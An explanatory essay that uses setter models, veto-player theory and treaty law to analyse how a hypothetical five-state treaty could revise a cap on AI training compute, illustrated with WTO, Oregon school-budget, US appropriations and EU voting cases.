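# Reversion Points and Veto Players in Treaty Rules for Revising an AI Compute Limit

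## A compute limit in a treaty annex and the vote to revise it

A reversion point is the outcome that takes effect when a vote to change a rule fails. Any body that votes on its rules has one, even if nobody wrote it down. The old rule may continue, lapse, or be replaced by some other arrangement. Political scientists have studied since the 1970s how this fallback affects what voters will accept. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's setter model describes the advantage it can give to whoever puts a proposal to the vote. George Tsebelis's veto player theory concerns the actors who must agree before anything can change. Both apply to treaties, including those, so far only drafts, in which states would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Some parties will eventually want to change the limit and others will not, and the result will depend on the voting rule and the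 reversion point.

### What the limit counts

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Totals run to more than twenty digits, so it is easier to give only the power of ten. A compute limit of 25 means 10^25 FLOP, and a treaty with that limit would forbid or regulate any training run above it. An increase of 1 on this scale multiplies compute by ten, and an increase of 0.5 multiplies it by a little over three.

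Regulators can use training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, as a proxy for what the model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives several reasons for doing so. A developer can estimate compute before a run begins, but can observe a model's abilities only once the model exists. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can potentially check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high limit affects only a few rich developers. These advantages matter only if compute tracks ability, and for that the study relies on scaling laws, the regular improvement in performance that researchers observe as training runs grow. Across 231 language models, larger runs produced lower error in predicting the next piece of text.

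The relationship between training compute and capability is looser than it was. Developers used to get most of their gains from pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Fine-tuning after that phase can add a lot of skill with modest extra compute, and some models now do much of their reasoning while in use, which a count of training operations doesn't include. Erben and colleagues still judged training compute the best measure available before deployment, because the alternatives did worse on the same requirements.

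Erben and colleagues also found reasons both to lower a limit and to raise it. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, while society's growing ability to cope with a given level of AI and a regulator's limited capacity to examine models may be reasons to raise it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and its developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and mitigate its risks. Erben and colleagues thought this threshold covered too many models and recommended raising it to 10^26.

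Enforcement is another reason to disagree. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors might find hidden computing facilities, concludes that satellites can mostly pick out sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip) and that detection gets much worse below that. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so a thousand of them at full speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days and 10^25 in about four months. Real runs are slower, but a state that wants a low limit still has to believe that someone can police it.

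### The limits proposed so far

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four focus on verification and leave the numerical compute limit open. The other four, all from 2025, specify a limit: the draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

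| Proposal | Forbids training above | Regulates training above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensing) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensing) |

The proposed prohibitions differ by a factor of a thousand, even though their proponents all favour a strict international agreement. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out all of them, while a limit of 10^27 would allow runs a hundred times larger than 10^25.

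No treaty with a compute limit is in force. The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not cap training. It had not taken effect by September 2026, two years after it opened for signature. It needs five ratifications, and only the European Union had deposited one, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. In November 2026 a UN conference on autonomous weapons agreed to two more years of talks without committing to binding limits (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). A limit on training looked no more likely. Hsiao reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026) that President Trump had rejected a slowdown, and that the executive who had proposed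 pacing AI development conceded that the United States and China might not achieve a verifiable limit.

### Articles, annexes and the conference of the parties

Treaties usually put their main obligations in numbered articles and technical detail, such as lists of substances, quotas and thresholds, in an annex. The annex binds the parties as much as the articles do, but many treaties set a different procedure for changing it. To amend an article, the parties adopt a new text and each state then ratifies it at home. A state that does not ratify is not bound by the change. To revise an annex, the parties can often adopt the new version at a meeting, and it applies after a fixed period without ratification. Some treaties let a state opt out of the revised annex by objecting in time.

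That meeting, usually called a conference of the parties, regularly brings together every state that has joined the treaty to review how the treaty is working and make the decisions its text leaves to the conference. Portfolio describes the Council of Europe's version, which would interpret the convention once it takes effect, follow its implementation and gradually work out shared expectations, without the powers of a court.

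The main reason to put a compute limit in an annex is speed. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote, consultation between ministries and new domestic law, and the Council of Europe convention received only one of the five ratifications it needs in two years. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. That is 16- to 25-fold in two years, or more than one step on the power-of-ten scale. A limit that the parties could change only by ratified amendment would often be out of date before the amendment applied. MIRI's draft similarly has a technical body update the thresholds, subject to veto, and reserves formal amendment by consensus for fundamental changes.

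The quicker route also makes each vote and the number of votes needed to revise the limit more important, because a state can no longer rely on its own parliament to keep a limit it opposes from binding it.

### Voting rules

Unanimity means that every party must vote in favour. Under consensus, a decision passes if no party present formally objects, so a silent or absent state does not block it. The difference matters for lukewarm states, which can let a decision pass under consensus without endorsing it. A firmly opposed state can block a decision under either rule.

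A simple majority is more than half of the votes. A qualified majority is a larger share fixed in the treaty, commonly two-thirds or three-quarters, and the treaty may add a condition, such as requiring particular states to be among those in favour. In a group of five where everyone votes, a simple majority takes three votes, while two-thirds and three-quarters both require four. The treaty must also specify whether the share is of all parties or only of those present and voting. If two of the five abstain and the others vote two to one in favour, a proposal that needs a simple majority passes when only those voting are counted but fails when all parties are. Under many environmental treaties, the parties first try for consensus and vote by qualified majority only as a last resort.

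### When the treaty is silent

Some treaties have no rules for revising them. General treaty law then applies, chiefly the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969, which codifies the rules on how states make, interpret and end treaties. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

Under Article 39, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. The scholarly commentary *Article 39. General rule regarding the amendment of treaties* calls this rule residual, meaning that it applies only where states have not agreed on a procedure of their own. Article 40 sets out a default procedure for treaties with more than two parties. Whoever wants to amend the treaty for everyone must notify all the contracting states, and each of them has the right to take part in deciding how to respond to the proposal and in negotiating the new text. The amended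 text binds only the states that join it. The old text continues to govern relations between a party that stays out and all the others.

An annex is part of its treaty, so the same rules apply to a number in an annex unless the treaty provides an easier route. Suppose five states have a compute limit of 25 and no clause on revision, and three of them agree to lower it to 24. The three are then bound to 24 toward each other, while all obligations to or from the other two stay at 25. The three cannot bind the other two to the lower limit, but the other two cannot stop them from adopting it among themselves, so a treaty with no revision clause does not work quite like one that requires unanimity. Another commentary on Article 39 distinguishes amendment, which is meant for all the parties, from modification under Article 41, in which some parties vary the treaty only among themselves, and adds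 that the distinction is hard to apply in practice.

Parallel obligations suit tariffs better than compute limits. A state can charge different tariffs to different partners, but a training run happens once, and its effects extend beyond the states that allowed it. The drafters of a compute treaty therefore have good reason not to leave revision to the Vienna Convention.

### What applies after a failed vote

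The status quo is the limit in force on the day of the vote. The default rule determines what applies if the vote fails. It is a treaty clause or, if the treaty has none, general law. The reversion point, or fallback, is the limit that results from the default rule. Many clauses keep the existing limit in force until the parties replace it, which makes the reversion point the same as the status quo. People therefore often use "status quo" for both.

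A recent trade dispute shows that the rule in force can differ from the rule that applies if members fail to agree. In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads, e-books and streaming. They never made the ban permanent, and renewed it from one ministerial conference to the next. The WTO (2024) decision kept it until the next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came earlier, and added that it "will expire on that date". The WTO decides by consensus. At the conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, 164 members agreed to extend the ban to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension, according to the USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). The USTR, the United States' trade negotiator, was the ban's main champion, so its account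 is partisan, but Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) also attributes the expiry to the failure to reach consensus.

When ministers met, the status quo was a ban on duties, and the reversion point was no ban. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* states that there is no longer a multilateral commitment preventing such duties. A default rule that ends a measure unless the parties renew it is called a lapse. If the 2024 decision had instead kept the ban until members agreed to end it, the same two objections under the same consensus rule would have left the ban in place. McLoone (2026), in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*, reported that the ban was still lapsed after a General Council meeting in early October 2026.

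The South Centre's *Unpacking the WTO MC13 Decision on the Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2024) records two earlier gaps in the ban, from December 1999 to November 2001 and from September 2003 to July 2004, after conferences that failed to adopt a declaration. The USTR's release therefore simplifies slightly when it describes the ban as lapsing after 28 years. No member introduced duties in either gap. A reversion point determines what states are free to do, but they might not use that freedom.

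If the compute limit is 25, a clause that keeps it in place until the parties replace it sets the reversion point at 25. If the clause instead lets the limit lapse, the reversion point is no limit. The drafters could also specify another number that applies automatically if the vote fails.

### Five states and a limit of 25

A hypothetical treaty has five parties, A to E, and a compute limit in its annex. Each state has an ideal point, the limit it would choose if it could decide alone.

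| State | Ideal point | In FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 10^23 |
| B | 23.5 | about 3.2 × 10^23 |
| C | 24 | 10^24 |
| D | 25 | 10^25 |
| E | 26 | 10^26 |

The limit in force is 25 on a power-of-ten scale. Each state has one vote, the number is the only issue, and each state prefers whichever of two options is closer to its ideal point on that scale.

These are all assumptions, and the ideal points do not describe real governments, but they are at least in the range of serious proposals. C's ideal point is the prohibition in MIRI's draft, and D's is Al Ramiah and colleagues' figure. E's is the number Erben and colleagues recommended to the European Union, though for a duty to notify and evaluate, not a ban. A and B are stricter than any of the four published prohibitions.

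The comparisons depend most on the assumption about distance. It makes a limit ten times too high exactly as bad for a given state as one ten times too low, so C would be indifferent between 23 and 25. A government that feared catastrophe from one oversized training run would prefer a limit well below its ideal point to one slightly above it. Treating both directions equally keeps the arithmetic simple, and anyone who doubts the assumption can redo the comparisons with a steeper penalty on one side.

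## What a proposer can win, given the fallback

Before the five states can vote on a new limit, one of them or some other body has to propose a number. The setter model describes how much that proposer can win. *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) developed the model to explain local spending in the United States, where a school board or public agency put a budget to a referendum and residents could only approve or reject it. Economists had usually assumed that majority votes produce the budget preferred by the median voter, the one with as many others wanting more as wanting less. Romer and Rosenthal argued that this holds only when rival proposals compete. If one body controls what reaches the ballot, the median voter has to choose between its offer and the fallback.

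### One proposer and one offer

In the model, one proposer, the setter, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Voters' preferences are single-peaked, meaning each voter has one ideal point and likes an option less the further it lies from that point in either direction. The law fixes the reversion point, or fallback. The proposer knows what every voter wants, and each voter votes for the offer if they like it at least as much as the fallback.

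The five states fit this description, and because they measure distance on the power-of-ten scale it is easy to work out what each will accept. A state with ideal point v, facing reversion point r, accepts a limit x if x is no further from v than r is:

|x − v| ≤ |r − v|

A state with ideal point v and fallback r accepts any limit between r and 2v − r. The two ends are equally far from v, on opposite sides. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov 2024) uses the same result with a fallback of zero, where a voter whose ideal point is y/2 accepts anything up to y.

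Suppose A, whose ideal point is 23, makes the proposal and needs three of the five votes. B's and C's votes are the easiest to add to its own. With a reversion point above 24, B's range extends further down than C's, so B accepts every limit that C accepts. C is therefore the pivotal state, and A only has to find the best limit for itself that C will vote for.

| Reversion point | Limits C accepts | A proposes | Votes in favour |
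|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 only | 24 (no change) | – |
| 24.5 | 23.5 to 24.5 | 23.5 | A, B, C |
| 25 | 23 to 25 | 23 | A, B, C |
| 28 | 20 to 28 | 23 | A, B, C, D |

When the reversion point is 24, C already has its ideal point, so A can change nothing. When it is 25, A gets its own ideal point of 23, a limit ten times stricter than the one C would choose. C accepts because 23 is as far from its ideal point as 25 is, and the model assumes that an indifferent voter votes yes. A could make sure of C's vote by offering slightly more than 23.

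Who proposes matters as much as the fallback. With a reversion point of 25, A obtains 23, B would obtain 23.5 and C would obtain 24, in each case the proposer's ideal point. D already has its ideal point, so it has nothing to propose. E wants 26 but cannot move the limit, because the other four prefer 25 to anything higher. The same states, voting rule and fallback can therefore produce a limit of 23 or 25, a hundredfold difference in compute.

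### Why a bad fallback helps the proposer

C accepts 23 because refusing would leave it with 25, which is just as bad. If the reversion point moves up from 24 to 24.5, the strictest limit that C accepts moves down from 24 to 23.5. As the reversion point moves further from C's ideal point, the range of limits C accepts widens by the same amount on the other side, and A can use all of the extra room until it reaches 23. Romer and Rosenthal describe this as a threat that grows stronger as the status quo gets worse for the voters. A failed vote would hurt A more than C, since 25 is two steps from A's ideal point and one from C's. This doesn't weaken A in the model, because C votes only once and cannot hold out for a better offer.

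A worse fallback stops helping A once the reversion point reaches 25. With a fallback of 28, C would accept a limit as low as 20, but A doesn't want one lower than 23, so it proposes 23. C then gains from the vote too, because it ends up one step from its ideal point instead of the four it would be under the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal's original setter had no such stopping point, because they assumed an official who wants the largest budget that voters will pass. They also considered a proposer with an ideal point of its own, who stops there for the same reason as A.

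The figure of 25 depends on the assumption that states mind a limit that is too loose as much as one that is too strict by the same amount. If C instead minded an excess twice as much as a shortfall, a reversion point of 24.5 would be as bad for C as a limit of 23, and A would get its ideal point with a fallback only half a step above C's own. A state that especially fears loose limits is therefore in a weaker position against a strict proposer when the fallback is loose.

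Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the effect with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, although the best size for the new bridge under a cost-benefit analysis doesn't depend on the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can pass a budget that every voter would like to cut. The decisive voter changes with the condition of the old bridge and isn't always the median one, because the voters' preferences have different shapes. C stays pivotal in the treaty example because all five states measure distance in the same way.

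The model also led Romer and Rosenthal to doubt a bill that the United States Congress was considering in the 1970s. It would have required Congress to reauthorise programmes at least every five years, in the hope of ending outdated ones. Romer and Rosenthal suggested that agencies running programmes a majority wanted to keep might gain from this, since they could ask for more when the alternative was nothing. Similarly, a treaty clause that lets a limit lapse helps a proposer who wants a strict limit if the pivotal state prefers a strict limit to none.

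### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon was an unusually good place for Romer and Rosenthal to test the model. A school district there could raise a certain amount of tax without asking its voters, which the state constitution set at a 1916 figure increased by 6% a year. Anything more needed approval in a referendum. The 1916 figures varied widely, and many districts had a fallback of zero or close to it. Neither current spending nor the school board could affect the fallback, because it depended on a sum fixed more than fifty years earlier. The setter model predicts that districts with a low fallback will spend more than similar districts with a high one, whereas the fallback would make no difference if the median voter always got the budget they wanted.

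*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) examined 111 Oregon school districts that held budget votes for the 1971–72 school year. Controlling for household income, the tax cost of spending to a typical household and the number of children per family, it estimated that a district needed a fallback of about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Districts just below that level proposed budgets about 14% higher than districts just above it, as the model predicts. Above that level, however, proposals rose slightly as the fallback rose, contrary to the simplest version of the model. Romer and Rosenthal's version with uncertain turnout allows a change in either direction. The Oregon data are better evidence that the threat of closed schools raises budgets than that spending closely follows the model's formula.

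The votes fit the model fairly well. A proposer who knew exactly what voters would accept would ask for as much as possible and win by the narrowest margin, and the average first proposal received about 53.5% of the vote. But only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget at the first attempt. Ladha and colleagues estimated that asking for $50 too much per pupil would cut the expected yes vote from 53.5% to about 44.6%, so a moderate misjudgement was enough to lose.

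Comparing districts with one another is a weak test because those with low 1916 figures may differ from the others in ways that the data do not capture. A 1987 change in the law provided a different kind of test. By the late 1980s voters in several districts had rejected their levies and forced schools to close, and Education Week (1989) reported that 100 of the state's 303 districts still had to ask their voters for a levy every year. Ballotpedia's *Oregon Limits on School District Property Taxes, Measure 2 (May 1987)* records that voters approved a "safety net" with 55.54% of the vote. The measure let a district keep collecting the levy that its voters had last approved, even if they rejected a new one.

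Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, used this change to test the model again. From 1987 to 1990 the fallback was at least the previous year's dollar spending, where it had often been zero or very low. They found that the safety net sharply limited proposers' ability to get large budgets approved by using the fallback as a threat. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between districts because the rule changed while the districts stayed the same, although other changes in Oregon during those years could have contributed. The old rule resembled a treaty clause that lets a limit lapse, and the new one a clause that keeps the existing limit in force.

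Romer and Rosenthal contributed to most of this work, so evidence from other researchers is useful. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) studied Oregon referenda from 1981 to 1986. It found that the median voter's characteristics were related to spending, but that the decisions of school boards and administrators also mattered. This is less one-sided than the pure setter model. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley also found mixed results in a study of 544 New York districts in 1975–76. Large districts behaved more like proposers seeking the biggest possible budget, while proposals in small districts were closer to what the median voter wanted.

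### Spending bills in Congress

The same logic applies when the proposer is a legislature and the only voter who matters is a president with a veto. In *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, Kiewiet and McCubbins studied the annual bills that fund American government agencies. If Congress and the president fail to agree before the financial year starts, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that typically funds an agency at last year's rate or the rate in the bills Congress has already passed, whichever is lower. This low fallback helps a president who wants to spend less, but not one who wants to spend more.

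Suppose Congress wants to give an agency $100 million and the fallback is $80 million. A president whose ideal figure is $85 million accepts anything up to $90 million, by the formula 2v − r, where v is his ideal figure and r is the fallback. Congress has to come down to $90 million unless two-thirds of its members would override a veto. A president who wants $110 million prefers $100 million to the fallback, so he can't credibly threaten a veto and Congress can pass the bill it wants.

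Kiewiet and McCubbins compared presidents' requests with the final sums for 43 agencies between the financial years 1948 and 1979, a total of 1,230 cases. Where the president wanted less than Congress, a 1% higher request was associated with about 1% more money. Where he wanted more, it was associated with only about 0.46% more. A larger share of Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee usually raised spending, but only when Congress had the advantage. Presidents vetoed 18 of these spending bills, none because it provided too little.

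Under the strict model, the 0.46 should be zero. Kiewiet and McCubbins suggest two reasons it is not: presidents have other ways to influence Congress, and bills covering many agencies allow some trading. They first judged who held the advantage by whether the final sum was above or below the request. Sorting cases this way could itself produce part of the result, so they replaced the division with estimated probabilities to reduce the problem. The difference between 1.01 and 0.46 is large enough to support the model's main prediction, that a veto is worth much more to a side that can accept the fallback.

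This case also shows why the legal fallback may differ from the one that affects bargaining. Without a continuing resolution, an agency's annual funding would legally fall to zero. In theory, the committee that writes the bills could have used that threat to get what it wanted, but the threat was not credible because its members were rarely willing to see agencies close. In Oregon, Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters behaved as if their schools received no state grants, and so thought a rejected budget would leave the schools with less money than it really would. Proposers benefited from the mistake. A state voting on a compute limit will likewise consider what it expects to happen after a failed vote, whether or not that matches the treaty text.

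### When other states can amend the proposal

In *The Setter Model* (1990), a review of later research, Rosenthal wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The model's predictions depend on the rules of procedure, what the participants know about each other, and whether voters look ahead. Treaty negotiations depart from the model's assumptions on several of these points.

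The proposer's advantage depends heavily on the ban on amendments. Suppose A proposes 23 with a reversion point of 25, but any state can move an amendment that passes by simple majority. C moves to replace 23 with 24. D and E vote with C because 24 is closer to what they want, so the amendment has the three votes it needs. B is equally far from 23 and 24, and the amendment passes however B votes. The states then choose between 24 and the fallback of 25, and A, B and C vote for 24. A gains one step instead of two. Romer and Rosenthal contrasted their own case with this competitive one, in which the median voter's ideal point wins. With open amendments, 24 would also win here at any other reversion point above 24.

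Rules that make amendment harder than approval restore much of the proposer's power. Article 293 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is a strong example. In most cases, the Council of member governments can amend a European Commission proposal only unanimously, although it can often adopt one by qualified majority. A government that dislikes part of a proposal may therefore find it easier to accept the whole than to get that part changed.

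### When the proposer is unsure what others will accept

In the model a proposer never loses a vote, because it knows what the pivotal voter will accept. With less information it has to choose between a safe proposal and an ambitious one. Suppose the reversion point is 25 and A thinks C's ideal point is either 24 or 24.5. In the first case C accepts 23, and in the second it accepts nothing stricter than 24. A can propose 24 and be sure of success, or propose 23 and risk being left with 25. Since 24 is one step from A's ideal point and 25 is two, A should propose 23 if it thinks C's ideal point is more likely to be 24 than 24.5. Sometimes that proposal will fail even though C would have accepted 24. If the reversion point is 28, C accepts 23 in both cases, so the uncertainty makes no difference.

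C therefore has a reason to seem harder to satisfy than it is. If it convinces A that its ideal point is 24.5 when it is really 24, A will offer 24, exactly what C wants. Kiewiet and McCubbins noticed that a president who wants less spending than Congress could likewise gain by pretending to want even less. They thought that Congress would learn to discount such claims, and that voters might punish a president for complicated deceptions. Governments negotiating a treaty may have more room to exaggerate, because they can keep their instructions secret.

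The example also assumes that the proposer makes only one offer. If A can revise its offer, C will compare 23 with what it expects A to offer next, and the fallback matters less. A would take C's refusal of 23 as a sign that C's ideal point is 24.5, and would then offer 24. A patient C with an ideal point of 24 would therefore refuse 23 and wait for 24. Economists call this problem the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase's argument that a monopolist selling a durable good cannot keep its price high if customers expect a later cut.

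Evdokimov shows that the conjecture can fail when people bargain over a policy instead of a price. A buyer always prefers a lower price, but a voter with an ideal point doesn't always prefer a smaller change. Suppose C's ideal point is either 23.5 or 24.5. If it is 23.5, C likes the limits 23 and 24 equally, so it gains nothing by refusing 23 to wait for 24. If it is 24.5, C refuses 23 and A can then propose 24. In this example, A does better with two offers than with one. Being able to revise a proposal hurts the proposer when the voter's possible ideal points are close together, and can help when they are far apart.

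The Oregon elections suggest that a proposer can return with another offer without conceding much. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) implied that a school board facing uncertain turnout and a sequence of elections should ask for a little less each time. In the 42 districts where the first vote failed, 16 school boards put the same budget to voters again and three asked for slightly more. Only 10 cut the proposal by more than 2%. The second vote succeeded in 25 of the 42. Ladha and colleagues thought that more supporters might turn out as the schools became more likely to close. A treaty body has no large electorate to mobilise, so this part of the result may not carry over.

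### Who proposes in treaty bodies

Most treaties differ from the setter model because they let any party propose changes, so any state can offer a rival text. Under the convention on trade in endangered species (CITES), any party may propose a change to the two main lists of protected species. It must send the text to the secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, at least 150 days before the meeting. The conference's rules of procedure allow delegates to narrow a proposal or make it more precise, but not to widen it. If a compute treaty had such a rule, C could still soften A's proposal from 23 to 24, because that would be a smaller change. No state could use an amendment to make the limit stricter than A had proposed.

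Technical bodies can control which proposals reach the parties. Under the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants, a party nominates a chemical, the secretariat checks that the nomination contains the required information, and a committee of experts reviews the evidence and recommends whether the conference should act. If the committee sets a nomination aside, the party can resubmit it and eventually take the matter to the conference. The committee can delay a proposal, and its recommendation carries weight, but the conference decides. Secretariats usually have no formal right to propose a change, although their control of documents and deadlines may influence what the parties discuss.

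A chair can resemble the model's proposer more closely, particularly where decisions need consensus. When negotiators cannot agree on a text, the chair often writes a compromise and presents it late, when there is little time to reopen it. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, the French presidency presented the final text only hours before the delegates adopted it. Any state could still have objected, so the presidency had to find a text that everyone could accept, but it had considerable freedom to choose among such texts.

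Under MIRI's draft, if the states with a veto could only accept or reject a new threshold, the technical body that updates it would be making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, much as Romer and Rosenthal's school boards did.

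## Veto players, the states whose agreement is required

The setter model takes the number of votes a proposal needs as given and predicts how much the proposer can win. Veto player theory identifies the actors who can block a change and the range of changes they would all accept. George Tsebelis developed it to compare national governments. Political scientists had been comparing presidential systems with parliamentary ones, one chamber with two, and two parties with many, but separately. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) argued that all these arrangements affect policy in the same way, through the number of actors who must agree to a change, how far apart they are and how united each of them is. His book *Veto Players* (2003) extends the argument to courts, bureaucracies and the European Union.

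### Individual and collective veto players

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary for a change. A president with a veto is an individual veto player, while a parliament is a collective one because its members decide by vote. A parliament can agree to a change that some of its members oppose.

The same members can form one veto player or several. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) describes a parliament of five parties with equal numbers of seats. If any three can combine to pass a law, no single party's agreement is required, and the parliament is one collective veto player. If three parties form a lasting coalition and pass only what all three accept, each of them has a veto, and fewer laws can pass.

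Under unanimity, each of the five states in the compute treaty is a veto player. If three or four votes are enough, no single state is a veto player, and only the conference as a whole has to agree. The European Community made a similar change in 1987. Its governments had in practice decided by unanimity until the Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of laws followed, and Tsebelis credits the new rule with the completion of the single market within five years. The governments that changed the rule also wanted a single market, so the rule probably wasn't the only cause.

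### Why an extra veto player never makes change easier

The winset is the set of limits that enough voters prefer to the reversion point. For one state, it is the range that the state would accept instead of the fallback. If several states all have to agree, it is the overlap of their ranges. With the reversion point at 25, the overlap shrinks as each state in turn receives a veto:

| State | Limits it accepts | Limits that it and all the states above it accept |
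|---|---|---|
| A | 21 to 25 | 21 to 25 |
| B | 22 to 25 | 22 to 25 |
| C | 23 to 25 | 23 to 25 |
| D | 25 only | 25 only |
| E | 25 to 27 | 25 only |

Adding a veto player can shrink the set of changes that all veto players would accept, or leave it the same, but can't enlarge it. An extra veto player therefore never makes change easier, whatever its preferences and however many issues are at stake.

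Distance between veto players has a similar effect. If A and B are the only veto players, they can agree on any limit from 22 to 25. If A's partner is C, the range is 23 to 25, and if it is D, no other limit can replace 25. Tsebelis states this result for players who move further apart along the same line. A longer list of veto players isn't necessarily a bigger obstacle than a shorter one, since five states that nearly agree may leave more room for change than two that are far apart.

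Some veto players make no difference to which limits can pass. Suppose A and C have vetoes and the treaty then gives one to B, whose ideal point of 23.5 lies between theirs. B accepts everything from 22 to 25, which includes the whole range of 23 to 25 that A and C both accept. A state prefers a new limit to the fallback when its ideal point is on the new limit's side of the midpoint between the two, so if A and C are both on that side, every state between them is too. Tsebelis proves the same result for any number of issues and calls it absorption, so in this example A and C absorb B.

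Under unanimity, A and E absorb the other three states. A treaty with 100 parties whose ideal points all lay between 23 and 26 would be just as hard to revise as one between A and E alone. Admitting a state with an ideal point of 27 would make it harder to tighten any limit above 26, because the new member would want a looser limit than any existing party. The number of parties is therefore a poor guide to how hard a treaty is to revise.

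### Blocking a stricter limit

Suppose the reversion point stays at 25 and A, B and C want a stricter limit. Under unanimity, either D or E can block the change, D because 25 is already its ideal limit and E because it wants a looser one. D's veto makes no difference while E also has one, but it would matter if E left the treaty or changed its mind.

If four votes are enough, A, B and C need one more, so D and E can block the proposal only if both refuse it. This makes them a blocking minority, the smallest group whose refusal defeats a proposal. If three votes are enough, A, B and C can pass any limit from 23 to 25, because all three accept that range. This winset is the same as the range C accepts, so on a single issue a conference that decides by simple majority behaves like its median member.

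A limit is in the core if no proposal can defeat it when it is the reversion point. The core depends only on the voting rule and the states' ideal points, whereas the winset also depends on the reversion point.

| Votes needed | Smallest number of states that can block | Winset when the fallback is 25 | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 23 to 25 | 24 only |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | no change possible | 23.5 to 25 |
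| 5 of 5 | 1 | no change possible | 23 to 26 |

When the limit is 25, only A, B and C want a stricter one, one vote short of the four required. If the limit were 25.1, D would join them. When the limit is 23.5, only C, D and E want a looser one, but B would join them if it were 23.4. The core grows with the number of votes needed, because a larger majority is harder to assemble in either direction.

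The limit of 25 is at the edge of the four-vote core. If D's ideal point moved from 25 to 24.5, four states would want a stricter limit and could agree on anything from 24 to 25. A modest change in one government's position could therefore cut the limit tenfold. Under unanimity, the limit would stay at 25 because E would still object.

A bloc can bring back vetoes that the treaty has removed. Suppose three votes are enough, but B, C and D agree to support only proposals that all three accept. D then has a veto inside the bloc, and the limit stays at 25. This arrangement leaves B and C worse off on the compute limit, so they would need some other reason to join. Counting the veto players in a treaty therefore requires looking at standing alliances as well as the voting clause.

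### Votes on several issues at once

If a conference votes by simple majority on a package that combines the compute limit with other matters, such as an inspection budget, the core may disappear. Tsebelis shows that when three legislators decide on two issues and their ideal points do not lie on one straight line, some majority always prefers an alternative to the status quo.

A higher voting threshold makes a core more likely. Tsebelis (2013), in *Bridging Qualified Majority and Unanimity Decision-Making in the EU*, cites a result by the economist Joseph Greenberg. A core is certain to exist if

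q > n / (n + 1)

where q is the share of votes needed and n is the number of issues. For one issue this means more than half of the votes, for two more than two-thirds, and for three more than three-quarters. Four votes out of five, or 80%, guarantee a core for up to three issues, whereas three out of five guarantee one only for a single issue. A proposer who faces deadlock on the compute limit may therefore find a majority by adding another issue to the text.

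Tsebelis's third proposition is that a collective body deciding by simple majority tends to allow more change when its members' views are more dispersed. With a high threshold, more dispersed views usually allow less change. Under the four-vote rule, for instance, D's move towards the stricter states made change possible.

### The status quo and the fallback

Veto player theory usually measures the winset from the status quo. This works for most national legislation because the old law stays in force when a new bill fails. Tsebelis acknowledged that "default solution" was a more accurate term than "status quo", and noted that a system must be able to act when its default is worse than the existing policy.

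The winset, the set of proposals that every veto player would accept, has to be measured against whatever follows a failed vote, which may not be the existing limit. In treaties this difference can decide who has blocking power, as it did when the WTO's ban on digital customs duties lapsed. Tsebelis calls resistance to change "policy stability", but having many veto players preserves the existing limit only if the default rule keeps it in force, and otherwise preserves the fallback.

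### Counting coalitions in the European Union

The European Union has revised its voting rules several times, which makes it a useful case for comparing them. The Treaty of Nice was agreed before the Union grew from 15 to 25 members in 2004. Under it, a qualified majority in the Council, where the governments vote, required about 70% of the weighted votes, a majority of states, and states with 62% of the population. A convention then drafted a constitution that dropped the weighted votes and lowered the population share to 60%. The version that governments signed in October 2004 set the thresholds at 55% of the states and 65% of the population. It also required at least four states to block a decision, so that three large ones could not do so alone.

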